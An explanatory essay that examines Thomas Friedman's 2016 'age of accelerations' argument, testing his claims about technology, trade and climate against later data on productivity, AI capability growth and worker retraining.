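# Thomas L. Friedman's "Age of Accelerations": The 2016 Argument and His Later Reading of AI

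## The book's argument: three forces speeding up at once

Thomas L. Friedman is the foreign affairs columnist of The New York Times, a three-time winner of the Pulitzer Prize and the author of *The World Is Flat* (2005), a bestseller about globalization. In November 2016 he published *Thank You for Being Late*. In it he argues that computing, globalization and environmental change are all speeding up together, and that people and institutions cannot adjust quickly enough. He calls this period the "age of accelerations." In a column of January 13, 2015, excerpted in *All in acceleration...all at once*, he had already written that the same three forces were wearing down middle classes and breaking weak states.

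The title *Thank You for Being Late* comes from Friedman's working breakfasts in Washington. When guests arrived late and apologized, he found that he did not mind, because the wait had given him a few minutes to think. He builds the first of the book's four parts, "Reflecting", around such pauses. The longest was the time he spent getting to know Ayele Bojia, an Ethiopian exile who worked as a parking cashier in Bethesda, Maryland, and wrote a political blog with readers in about thirty countries. Friedman offered to teach Bojia how to write a column, and to do that he had to spell out his own theory of "the Machine", his shorthand for the biggest forces shaping events. Part II, "Accelerating", sets out that theory. Part III, "Innovating", traces the effects of these forces on work, politics and local life, and Part IV, "Anchoring", draws the conclusions.

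Friedman also made the argument aloud many times. Two transcripts from his book tour, the Brookings Institution's *Thank You for Being Late* (2016) and the Carnegie Council's *Thank You for Being Late* (2017), record it in nearly the same words.

### The three forces and how they drive each other

Friedman gives each force a nickname. He calls technology "Moore's law", after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. In 1965, when Moore ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, he predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. That came true, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling roughly every two years. Friedman uses the phrase for technological change in general, as he told his Brookings Institution audience.

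"The Market" is Friedman's term for digital globalization, such as Facebook and Twitter posts, PayPal payments, and university courses that anyone with a connection can take. He says the kind of globalization that moves containers on ships is declining. "Mother Nature" covers climate change, biodiversity loss and population growth. The grouping is odd because population growth is partly a cause of the other two, but it lets him treat pressure on the planet as a single force.

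Computing comes first in the chain. Cheaper chips and faster networks let people turn a service into data and send it across borders, so Moore's law drives globalization. More globalization then brings more climate change, presumably because more people produce and consume more. Friedman adds that globalization also brings more solutions, which is part of why he calls himself an optimist.

The forces also combine in particular cases. Friedman (2016), in *Why the world changed in 2007*, describes West African migrants driven off the land by drought and poverty, who had seen Europe on their smartphones and were using WhatsApp to organize the journey. John Micklethwait, who reviewed the book for The New York Times in *The Message of Thomas Friedman's New Book* (2016), cites two more cases from it. In Niger, climate change is wrecking crops while better technology keeps more children alive, so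 the population is on course to grow from 19 million to 72 million by 2050. In finance, a 36-year-old working from his parents' flat near Heathrow used "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them. According to the book, this set off a "flash crash" that took 9 percent off the Dow Jones index.

These cases support the claim that the forces compound one another's effects, but they offer less support for the stronger claim that each force speeds up the others. Nearly all the influence runs outward from technology, which Friedman calls the "über driver" of the three. Migration is the best example of influence in another direction, from climate change back to globalization, but nothing in the Niger or trading-floor cases makes chips improve faster. Friedman's account is closer to one driving force, technology, with two large consequences that then collide, than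 to three equal forces.

### What doubling does

The argument depends on exponential growth, and Friedman is right that most people have little feel for it. A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows over *t* years by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*). If it doubles every 24 months, it doubles five times in ten years and ends up 32 times as large, but if it doubles every 30 months, it doubles only four times and ends up 16 times as large. Moore originally forecast a doubling every 12 months, which over ten years gives a factor of 1,024. This is how he got from about 60 components on a chip to about 60,000.

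The doubling time matters a great deal. Friedman told the Carnegie Council that the interval for chips had been 24 months and was "now closer to 30", then added, "Never mind." The extra six months halve the growth over a decade and cut it by a factor of 32 over fifty years, from about 34 million times to about one million. His underlying point still holds. At either pace, each doubling adds slightly more than all the earlier ones combined, so a process that seemed slow for decades comes to feel violent even though its doubling time hasn't changed.

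His favorite illustration came from Intel's celebration of fifty years of Moore's law, held at a San Francisco museum in May 2015, where he interviewed Moore on stage. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, opened the evening by comparing the company's first microprocessor, from 1971, with its latest. The new chip offered 3,500 times the performance and 90,000 times the energy efficiency at about one 60,000th of the cost, Friedman reported in *Moore's law turns 50* (2015), a column that ran in The Daily Astorian. Intel's engineers had calculated that a 1971 Volkswagen Beetle improved at the same rates would now go 300,000 miles per hour, get 2 million miles per gallon, and cost four cents. Lashinsky (2015), who was also there, reported the same figures in *Intel celebrates Moore's Law… with Gordon Moore*.

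Dividing the imagined Beetle's figures by Intel's multipliers gives a car that does about 86 miles per hour and 22 miles per gallon and costs $2,400, so the engineers scaled up each trait of the Beetle by the matching figure for chips. But Intel's 3,500-fold gain in performance over 44 years is just under twelve doublings, or one every three and three-quarter years, which is considerably slower than the two-year rule for components would suggest. Moore, who was more careful than his admirers, said "No exponential like this goes on forever" when he spoke to Friedman.

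The book's everyday comparison works less well than the Beetle. John Kelly, an IBM research executive, told Friedman that the only exponential people experience is a car accelerating or braking hard, and Friedman took this up in his talks as the feeling of merging onto a freeway. But speed grows exponentially only if it doubles at regular intervals, and a car that gains ten miles per hour every second doesn't do that. Shortform's *The State of the World Today*, part of a study guide to the book, has a better version, in which a car starts at 30 miles per hour and doubles its speed every ten minutes. It covers 5 miles, then 10, then 20, or 35 in half an hour, while a car that stays at 30 miles per hour covers 15.

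### The supernova and the four kinds of power

Friedman describes a computer as having five main parts: a processor, storage, networking, software and sensors such as the camera. All five have been improving at roughly the pace of Moore's law. He says they fused around 2007 into the cloud, the pooled computing and storage that people reach over the internet. Friedman finds the word "cloud" too soft and prefers "the supernova", after the explosion of a star, because he wants readers to think of a release of energy into the hands of people and machines. The term came from Craig Mundie, formerly head of research and strategy at Microsoft. Friedman told Publishers Weekly that Mundie puts the supernova above even fire and electricity, since those were enormous forces but had no intelligence in them.

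The release of energy changes four kinds of power. One is "the power of one", or what a single person can do. Friedman's examples were a president-elect who could address millions on Twitter without an editor, and the head of the Islamic State, who could do the same from Raqqa. Bojia and his blog are another example.

The power of machines has grown because computers can now sense and, in Friedman's word, think. He dates the public's discovery of this to February 14, 2011, when IBM's Watson system played two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and beat them to a clue that turned on a pun. (Something worn on a horse's foot and used by a dealer in a casino is a shoe.)

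Ideas now spread and collapse faster. Barack Obama went from opposing same-sex marriage to endorsing it within a few years, and South Carolina took down the Confederate flag at its capitol soon after a gunman murdered worshippers at a Black church in the state in 2015. Friedman includes false news among the ideas that spread faster.

The last power is "the power of many", meaning humanity as a whole, which Friedman describes as a force "of, in, and on nature". It connects the supernova to Mother Nature, because billions of people with amplified powers are now the main cause of climate change. The four powers do not fit together neatly, and when Friedman summarized the book in his newspaper that November, he listed only three, leaving out the power of many. They are still useful because they move the argument from chips, which few readers care about, to what people and crowds can now do to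 one another.

### Teller's graph and the adaptation gap

Friedman finds this acceleration alarming because he thinks people are not keeping up, a view he bases on a conversation with Astro Teller, the head of Google's research lab, Google X. Teller drew two lines on a whiteboard to show change over time. The line for how fast people and societies adapt rose gently. The line for technology stayed almost flat through the Middle Ages, when a person could live a whole life without seeing much change, then curved upward, crossed the first line and kept getting steeper. Teller made a mark just past the crossing and wrote "We are here." The adaptation gap is the distance between the two lines after they cross.

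Teller added rough time spans to the drawing. According to Shortform's summary, people a thousand years ago had two or three generations to get used to a large change. By the 1900s the world became noticeably different every 20 to 30 years, and adapting took nearly as long, about a generation. By 2016 the world was changing every five to seven years, but adapting took 10 to 15. The 2016 figures appear on page 33 of the book, as excerpted in service-science.info's *Book*, and in Micklethwait's review.

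By these figures, human adaptability has improved more than it appears to in the picture. Over a century, the time people need to adapt has roughly halved, from a generation to 10 or 15 years, but technology's cycle has shrunk to about a quarter of its former length. As a result, about two more technologies arrive by the time society has dealt with one.

On page 33, the 10 to 15 years are the time it takes to understand a new technology and then write laws and regulations for it. Teller's gently sloping line, however, is supposed to represent the average person as well as society, and the two can adapt at different speeds. A commuter can learn to use a ride-hailing app in an afternoon, while a city may argue for years over how to license the drivers. The adaptation gap is most convincing as a claim about institutions, and Friedman's best examples are about them. An American patent can take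 four or five years to obtain, and by then the invention may already be out of date. Friedman also borrows the economist Eric Beinhocker's distinction between physical technologies, such as chips, and "social technologies", such as laws, schools and management. In his telling, the physical ones advanced rapidly just as the financial crisis of 2008 stalled the social ones.

Critics attacked the graph. Matt Taibbi of Rolling Stone mocked it, and a columnist at Gizmodo Australia, who admitted to not having read the book, called it meaningless because it doesn't define "technology", its rate of change or human adaptability. The columnist is right about measurement. The vertical axis has no unit, nobody collected data for either line, and the point where they cross is one technologist's opinion. Friedman told his Brookings Institution audience that the drawing was an "abstraction", and it can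 only be read as one. It presents a hypothesis clearly, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The same columnist also pointed out that the hypothesis isn't new, since Alvin Toffler made much the same case in *Future Shock* in 1970.

### Learn faster, govern smarter

Teller then added a dotted line that lifted the adaptation curve toward the technology curve, and beside it he wrote "Learning faster and governing smarter." He told Friedman that the only adequate response is to raise society's ability to adapt. He rejects slowing technology, which would also narrow the gap between the curves, and he rejects giving up on regulation. Friedman adopts this answer in the book and turns it into a program of innovation "in everything other than technology". The program covers the five realms that he says the accelerations are reshaping: the workplace, politics, geopolitics, ethics and community.

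Friedman wants workers to keep learning throughout their lives, with help from artificial intelligence. In politics, he thinks the established parties exist to answer the questions of the New Deal, the industrial economy and the civil rights era, and that they will break apart. His own 18-point platform does not follow the usual party lines. It would introduce single-payer health care and replace corporate taxes with taxes on carbon, sugar, bullets and financial transactions. Micklethwait thought that even a quarter of the list would help the United States cope, but saw little prospect of Washington passing it. In geopolitics, Friedman worries most about frail states, which face strain from the three forces outside and pressure from newly connected citizens below. He begins his chapter on ethics by observing that life has moved into a realm where everyone is connected and nobody is in charge.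 He ends it by urging people to follow the Golden Rule, which he thinks is urgent now that one person may be able to do catastrophic harm.

Friedman puts most of his hope in community. In an interview for the IMF's *The Dizzy Pace of Change*, he said that people who feel "connected, protected and respected" are readier to experiment, while people who do not will want walls. If that is right, trust between neighbors helps raise Teller's lower line. He thinks national government is too slow for the job and the single family too weak, so the work falls to towns and cities. His model is St. Louis Park, the Minneapolis suburb where he grew up, which took in a large part of the city's Jewish population in the 1950s and has more recently taken in Somali families.

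Friedman chose the suburb of St. Louis Park because he loves it, and he does not claim that this one case settles whether people can adapt. He told audiences that he did not know whether the suburb would manage its second, harder round of inclusion. When Publishers Weekly asked whether people and institutions in general could adapt to change at this speed, he called that one of the book's central questions and said he could not answer it.

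## Whether technology, trade and climate change are really accelerating together

Friedman's evidence in the book is mostly conversation, and reviewers disagreed about how strongly it supported his argument. Micklethwait, one of the most generous, called the book "a master class in explaining" in a passage that the publisher Penguin reprints as praise, and said that readers would better understand how the forces "work together." David Henkin largely disagreed in The Washington Post, writing in the extract on Book Marks that the book "provides no clear way of unifying its subject." He found it more compelling where Friedman stopped labeling every trend an acceleration.

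The hostile reviews criticized Friedman's sources and remedies. Biswas (2016), in *Gaia with an iPad?*, complained that he takes most of his insights from heads of computer firms and venture capitalists, who agree that technology can save the world. That is a fair objection to a claim about speed, since people who sell technology have a reason to say that change is fast. Lehmann, in *Thomas Friedman's Latest Book Is a Tour Through His Troubled, Neoliberal Mind*, could hardly find an organizing idea and mocked the advice to re-engineer every institution, yet called the diagnosis "unobjectionable." Cassella (2016), in *Blinded by the supernova*, thought that none of the three accelerations was a discovery but that together they explained a good deal of recent unrest. So even unfriendly reviewers mostly did not dispute the acceleration itself, although it is the part of the book that can be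 tested with data.

### Two meanings of "accelerate"

A quantity can accelerate by rising in ever larger steps, as every exponential does, including the balance of a savings account that pays 2 percent a year. Much more rarely, it doubles in ever shorter times. Larger steps are enough to produce Friedman's "hockey stick" graphs. Teller's figures describe a stronger form of acceleration, in which the time between large changes keeps shrinking.

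Progress in chips can speed up in one of these senses while slowing down in the other. Suppose the number of components on a chip doubles from one billion to two billion in 24 months, then doubles again in 30 months, the change that Friedman conceded. The chip gains about 42 million components a month in the first period and about 67 million in the second, so a customer would see progress speeding up. But annual growth falls from 41 percent to 32 percent, so progress has slowed down when measured by doubling time. Moore's own revision in 1975 was a larger slowdown of the same kind.

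### Was 2007 the turning point?

Friedman calls his chapter on computing "What the Hell Happened in 2007?" He told the Carnegie Council that the year might prove to be the "single greatest technological inflection point" since Gutenberg's printing press. He supported this with a long list of products and companies, but several of the dates are wrong.

| Friedman's example for 2007 | When it happened |
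|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple unveiled it in January 2007 and began selling it in June |
| Kindle | Amazon released it in November 2007 |
| Android | Google announced it in November 2007; the first phone followed in 2008 |
| Airbnb | The founders rented out air mattresses in October 2007 and started the company in 2008 |
| Hadoop | The first release came out in 2006 |
| Google's purchase of YouTube | October 2006 |
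| Facebook's opening to anyone with an email address | September 2006 |
| GitHub | Work began in late 2007; the public launch came in April 2008 |
| A billion internet users | About 2005 |

The Carnegie Council corrected this in an editor's note to its transcript, explaining that the events happened "in and around 2007", as Friedman had put it in an article. The correction is accurate, but it spreads the events over about four years rather than one. Other short periods have impressive lists too. Between 1993 and 1995, the public got the Mosaic web browser, Amazon, eBay, the Java programming language and Windows 95. Friedman does not compare his period with any other, so his list does not show that it was the greatest.

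A more modest claim holds up, which is that Friedman's "supernova" seems to have become available to ordinary people in the mid-2000s. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, the iPhone arrived the next year, and within a few years a small company could reach customers everywhere without owning a server. Economists have data on the separate question of whether this changed the economy as much as he supposed.

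### Chips and AI

Even the slower pace of Moore's law has become harder to sustain. The economist Robert Gordon, citing work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes 15 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Companies have maintained the exponential growth that Friedman treats as driving everything else by putting far more people to work on it.

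Friedman's language fits AI best. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Growth has risen from a little over threefold a year to about tenfold, which is acceleration in the strict sense and the clearest example in any of Friedman's three forces. The tasks are largely software tasks, though, so the figure is weaker evidence about work such as nursing or plumbing.

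Costs have fallen just as dramatically. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three and a quarter months. But the decline is accelerating only if the halving time is getting shorter.

### Trade and the planet

Friedman's "Market" combines goods trade with digital flows, and he dismissed goods trade too quickly. The dollar value of world goods trade fell in 2015 and 2016, when he was finishing the book, but it recovered and passed its old peak. The World Trade Organization found that exports of services delivered over computer networks grew about 8 percent a year between 2005 and 2022, against a little under 6 percent for goods. At those rates, digital services double in about nine years and goods in about thirteen.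 Friedman was right that digital services are growing faster than goods, but they are growing far more slowly than chips are improving.

"Mother Nature" is a mixture as well. Warming at a constant rate would not be accelerating in either sense, however dangerous it was. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put human-caused warming at about 0.2°C per decade. Piers Forster and colleagues, in their 2025 update of the main climate indicators, put it at 0.27°C per decade for 2015 to 2024. The planet appears to be warming faster, so Friedman's word is justified here. Two reasons are record greenhouse gas emissions and cuts in sulfur pollution, which had been reflecting sunlight and offsetting part of the warming.

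Population fits the theory worst. Niger's population is exploding, as Friedman says, but world population growth has slowed. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at more than 2 percent a year and has since fallen below 1 percent, and fewer people are added each year than in the late 1980s.

### Gordon's objection

Gordon, who teaches at Northwestern University, makes the most serious case against the idea that recent technology has transformed the economy. He accepts that people are inventing a great deal. His *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018) reports that the number of US patents issued rose by 27.9 percent between 2006 and 2016, more than in the previous decade. He asks why all this invention has done so little for labor productivity, or output per hour of work.

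American output per hour grew 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75 percent from 1970 to 2006, and 0.97 percent from 2006 to 2016. Its doubling time, the kind of measure Friedman favors, rose from 25 years to 40 and then to 72. Gordon compares years with similar unemployment rates, so the business cycle does not explain the slowdown. Productivity growth also fell in western Europe, from 4.76 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s to 0.55 percent after 2006, although part of the earlier figure came from rebuilding after the war.

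Gordon argues that electricity, engines, running water and modern medicine changed nearly every part of life, and that some of those changes, such as going from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet or from an outhouse to indoor plumbing, can happen only once. The digital revolution mostly changed offices, and had much less effect on construction, education and health care. It gave the United States one good decade, from 1996 to 2006, when productivity grew 2.38 percent a year, and then the gains from spreadsheets, electronic catalogs and the web ran out. Gordon likes to ask audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets, and the Bush Center reports that they laugh because the answer is so obvious.

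This fits poorly with Friedman's chronology, because Gordon dates the end of the productivity boom to 2006, before both the supposed great leap and the financial crisis. In *Is US economic growth over?* (2012), Gordon had written that long-run growth prospects were "already dismal in 2007" and that euphoria over the internet had kept people from noticing.

But Gordon's figures are consistent with the adaptation gap, because a technology can disrupt politics, schools and friendships without raising output per hour, as social media may well have done. His account of AI is also out of date. In 2018 his examples were telephone voice menus and Amazon's book recommendations, and he expected steady, evolutionary change. He still told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that AI is "not going to be a revolution." He may yet be right about productivity, but his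 account no longer describes what AI can do.

Friedman's argument also has a historical defense. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, told Marketplace that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits, because firms had to reorganize around it. He calls this pattern a J-curve, in which the benefits stay hidden during years of investment and then rise steeply. If the technologies of the 2000s follow the same pattern, their benefits should be appearing about now.

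Productivity growth has picked up. It was 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, according to figures published by CME Group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest full-year change, 2.1 percent to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, 3.6 percent, but this is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, and such figures vary widely. At 2.2 percent a year, output per hour doubles in 32 years. That rate is clearly faster than in Gordon's last decade, even allowing for the difference in coverage: he measures the whole economy, while these figures leave out farms and government. It is still slower than his figure for 1920 to 1970.

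The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. Output per hour rises when workers produce more, but also when firms get the same output from fewer hours. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the latter can happen simply because firms are cutting excess hours left over from a downturn. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its productivity figures for much of 2024 and 2025 by revising hours down, with output unchanged.

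The economist Chad Syverson, in a 2026 paper for EIG, finds convincing gains from AI in particular businesses but concludes that nobody yet knows its effect on the economy as a whole. Daniel Rock, a co-author of Brynjolfsson's, told geekway that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, since generative AI is too new. Forecasts therefore vary widely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu, of MIT, expects AI to add about 0.55 percent to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) over a decade. Goldman Sachs has forecast that AI, once widely adopted, could raise US productivity by 15 percent over ten years.

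Even a productivity boom might not last. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions that raise productivity growth only while people are adopting them, such as the light bulb, from those with longer-lived effects. Their examples of the second kind are the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research. Gordon in effect puts the internet in the first group, but Friedman's argument requires AI to have the longer-lived effects.

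### Do the forces drive one another?

Data centers are a good test of Friedman's link from technology to Mother Nature, because they connect computing directly to the climate. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The link is therefore real and growing, but still small. Data centers cannot have caused much of the recent rise in the rate of warming, which is due far more to cars, power stations, factories and cleaner air.

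The link is also weaker than AI's progress would suggest. The agency's projection implies that electricity use doubles about every five years, while METR's time horizons double in less than four months. Better chips and software account for part of the difference because they let companies do more with each unit of electricity. The resulting warming also depends on whether governments and utilities choose gas or wind to generate that electricity.

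In the other direction, climate change mostly slows technology down. If a region runs short of power or cooling water, companies there build data centers more slowly. A warmer climate does not make chips improve faster, and if it affected AI research at all, it would probably raise its costs. On this evidence, Friedman is right that the forces interact but wrong to suggest that they all speed one another up. Some of the timing is also coincidence, as the financial crisis struck just after the iPhone appeared and neither caused the other.

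### What would settle it

Brynjolfsson and Gordon turned an argument like this into a test by betting $400 on whether US productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. Growth averaged about 2.2 percent over roughly the first six years, so it would have to average less than about 1.2 percent over the last four for Gordon to win. The bet depends only on how fast productivity grows. To learn whether AI was responsible, economists would also need to know whether the industries that adopted it most heavily raised their output or only cut hours.

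Friedman's larger claim needs to be tested the same way, with one agreed measure for each force. Computing could be measured by the cost of a fixed calculation, and AI by the time horizon on an unchanged set of tasks. Globalization could be measured by the inflation-adjusted value of digital trade, and climate change by the rate of warming, excluding the effects of El Niño and volcanoes. If doubling times shortened for computing and trade while the rate of warming kept climbing, "acceleration" would describe them all. To show that one force drives another, researchers would have to find that in places where the first rose faster, the second later did too, after allowing for income and energy prices.

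The adaptation gap is the hardest to measure and matters most to the book. Measuring it would require a long list of technologies, from the telephone to the chatbot, and the number of years between each one's wide adoption and the first workable laws for it. If that lag has grown relative to the time between major inventions, then the lines for technological change and human adaptability on Teller's graph have crossed.

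## Intelligent machines, jobs and learning to keep up

In 2016, Friedman described machine intelligence more as collecting data than as reasoning. He told the Carnegie Council that cheap sensors had given machines "all five senses", and the supernova let companies store and search whatever the sensors picked up. In a passage of the book quoted by service-science.info, he describes how companies digitize everything, store it, analyze it with software and apply the lessons to old businesses such as taxis. He cited Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion, as proof that machines could now think.

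Watson was a remarkable but narrow piece of engineering. Given a clue, it searched a large store of text for hundreds of possible answers, scored each one against the evidence, and pressed the buzzer only if the best score was high enough. IBM's engineers used machine learning to weight the scores, training it on old *Jeopardy!* clues. Watson's skill at the game did not carry over to medicine, where IBM tried hardest to sell it. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson project and then shelved it. In 2018 the health news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents describing some of Watson's cancer advice as unsafe and incorrect. IBM sold much of its Watson health business to an investment firm in 2022, and a year later reused the name, as watsonx, for tools built on generative AI.

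AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, offered a better guide to the future before the book came out. In March 2016 it beat one of the world's best Go players after learning from human games and then from games against itself. Developers of today's language models go much further. They train one network to predict text, and it learns to translate, write code and answer legal questions, although nobody built those skills one by one. Friedman's summary of the book for the Carnegie Council describes nothing like this. He could hardly have described language models, since Google researchers published the design behind them only in 2017, but the gap affects his argument about jobs. Unlike a machine that does one task, a machine that picks up skills from text threatens office work in general, including some of the jobs that displaced workers might retrain for.

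Friedman also said that people had worked first with their hands and then with their heads, and would next work with their hearts, because "hearts are the one thing machines can never have." He expected the best-paid jobs to be "STEMpathy" jobs, which combine technical skill with empathy. He cited Paint Nite, a business that runs painting evenings in bars, as a sign of the demand for human company.

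Machines can produce sympathetic prose, even if Friedman is right that they have no hearts. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 patient questions, without telling them who had written each answer. The evaluators rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against about 5 percent of the doctors'. The comparison favors the chatbot because the doctors were volunteers typing on a public forum. Still, the evaluators judged replies by how they read, as many customers do.

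His sequence of hands, heads and hearts has also aged badly, because language models threaten mental work more than manual work. In a Harvard Gazette interview about retraining (2025), a researcher listed customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks among the common occupations most exposed to AI. The least exposed on the researcher's list included movers, packagers and drivers of industrial trucks.

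### Turning AI into IA

Friedman writes that robots "are not destined to take all the jobs" and will do so "only if we let them." He proposes turning AI into IA, by which he means intelligent assistance, intelligent assistants and intelligent algorithms, and he gives one main example of each. He told WorkingNation that so much was changing between school and work that he almost wrote a book about that alone.

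Friedman's example of intelligent assistance is AT&T, the telephone company. By his account, its chief executive began each year by telling employees where the business was going and what skills they would need. An internal system similar to LinkedIn then showed each employee which of those skills they lacked. Someone with seven of the ten skills for a job could take online courses in the other three from Udacity, and AT&T would pay up to $8,500 a year. Employees could also take an online master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech for about $6,000. They had to study at home, after work. In return, AT&T promised to offer them new jobs before looking outside the company.

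AT&T's early results were good. John Donovan, then one of its senior executives, and Cathy Benko reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that retrained employees had filled half of the company's technology management jobs between January and May of that year. But ambitious people are more likely both to take courses and to win promotion, so the result may reflect who signed up rather than the effect of the training. The evidence on the Georgia Tech degree is firmer. Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais compared applicants just above and just below an admissions cutoff. Most of those who missed it did not enroll elsewhere, so the cheap online degree was reaching people who would not otherwise have gone back to study.

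The bargain did not protect employment at AT&T as a whole. The company had about 281,000 employees at the end of 2015 (Friedman said 360,000) and about 141,000 at the end of 2024. Part of the fall came in 2021, when AT&T moved its satellite television business, DirecTV, into a separate company. AT&T both bought and spun off WarnerMedia between the two dates, so that business accounts for none of the fall. According to VentureBeat's *New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman tells us how to live*, an employee who committed to a lifetime of learning could get a lifetime job. Friedman was more careful at the Carnegie Council, where he called lifelong learning the "only way" to remain a lifelong employee, which makes it a requirement for keeping the job but not a guarantee.

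The intelligent assistants Friedman describes are tablets used by janitors at Qualcomm, the chip company in San Diego. Qualcomm put sensors on the pipes, taps, doors, windows, lights and computers in six of its 64 buildings. When something broke, the system alerted a janitor by iPad and explained how to repair the fault or where to get it repaired. Zach St. Louis (2017), reporting on Friedman's appearance at the Aspen Institute, describes janitors who patrol the halls with these tablets instead of waiting for a call. Qualcomm had started calling them "maintenance technologists", and they gave tours to foreign visitors.

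Friedman emphasizes what this did for the janitors' dignity, but he does not tell his audience whether their pay rose or whether Qualcomm still needed as many of them. Without those facts, the case proves little. Software that holds the expertise can let a janitor do a technician's work for better pay, but it can also let a company hire a janitor instead of a technician.

Economists have since found much better support for the idea. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer service agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained roughly twice that. Friedman hoped intelligent assistants would do just this, but customer service is also one of the occupations most exposed to replacement, which is awkward for him.

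Friedman's example of an intelligent algorithm is free practice software for the SAT, the American college admissions test. He says families who could pay $200 an hour for a tutor used to buy their children an extra 20 or 30 points. In 2015 Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons online, joined with the College Board, which runs the test, to offer practice to everyone. After a student takes the preliminary test, the software identifies weak topics, such as fractions and right angles, and sets exercises on them. It may then suggest an advanced math course that nobody in the student's family has heard of. Friedman says two million students used the service in one year.

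In 2017 the College Board published results for about 250,000 students. Those who practiced for 20 hours gained an average of 115 points between the preliminary test and the SAT, while those who did not use the service gained 60. The 55-point difference is larger than Friedman's estimate for a private tutor. But the students chose how long to practice, and a teenager who puts in 20 hours is probably more determined than one who puts in none, and may also be taking harder classes. To measure the software's own effect, researchers would have to strongly encourage a random half of a group to practice, then compare the two halves.

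None of the three cases needed much artificial intelligence. AT&T had a database of skills and a tuition budget, Qualcomm had sensors, and Khan Academy had a program that matched wrong answers to exercises. Friedman's proposal is therefore more practical than it sounds, since a town or company could copy any of the three without waiting for a breakthrough. Whatever success they had also came before machines could do much of the work that people were training for.

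### What retraining achieves

The results of randomized trials of retraining depend heavily on the kind of program. In the 2010s the research firm Mathematica tested the main federal job training program in 28 local areas by randomly assigning access to its services. One-to-one help from staff raised people's earnings, but access to money for training did not, at least in the first 30 months, although some people in the comparison groups found training elsewhere.

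Programs that train people for particular industries do far better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of several such programs in a 2020 working paper and found that they raised earnings by 11 to 40 percent. The programs screen applicants, teach skills that local employers want and can verify, and help with practical problems such as child care. Most of the gain came from moving people into better-paying industries rather than from getting more of them into work. In AT&T's bargain, the employer names the skills first and has jobs waiting. The trials are better evidence for that design than AT&T's own figures are, but they don't support the more general advice to keep learning.

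The trials mostly enrolled low-wage workers, and few were about AI. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) looked at AI directly, using records from the same federal program for 2012 to 2023. It matched about 108,000 spells of training with similar workers who had received only job-search help. Trainees from highly AI-exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, a gain of nearly 15 percent relative to the average trainee's earlier earnings of around $40,000 a year.

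The details fit Friedman's argument less well. He imagined workers keeping pace with the machines, but most of the people who did well out of retraining seem to have moved away from AI-exposed work. Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive work gained only about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than exposed workers who trained for something more general. In a later version with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gains for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024, and they attribute the rise mainly to people moving into jobs less exposed to AI.

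The estimates are probably somewhat high. Training was not assigned at random, although caseworkers had a say in who got it. The sample also includes only people with earnings in each of the three quarters after the program, so it misses trainees who found no work. In the 2025 version, the gains came mostly from years when employers were short of workers. If labor shortages explain the gains, they would shrink in a recession, when more people would need them.

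Many workers exposed to AI may manage without much help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. A group of 6.1 million, many of them clerical workers, is more worrying because they have high exposure and poor prospects elsewhere. Year Up, one of the most successful industry training programs, costs about $28,000 per participant. Training all 6.1 million at that price would cost about $170 billion, which is a large but not unthinkable sum for a rich country.

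### Are the machines winning the race?

The opposing view is that no training will be fast enough. Martin Ford argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that machines would take over skilled as well as routine work, so more education would not protect workers, and he proposed a guaranteed income. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. This argument, like Friedman's, is about speed. Year Up takes about a year, and at the latest rate measured by METR, AI models would be handling tasks ten times as long when a student finished as when the student started.

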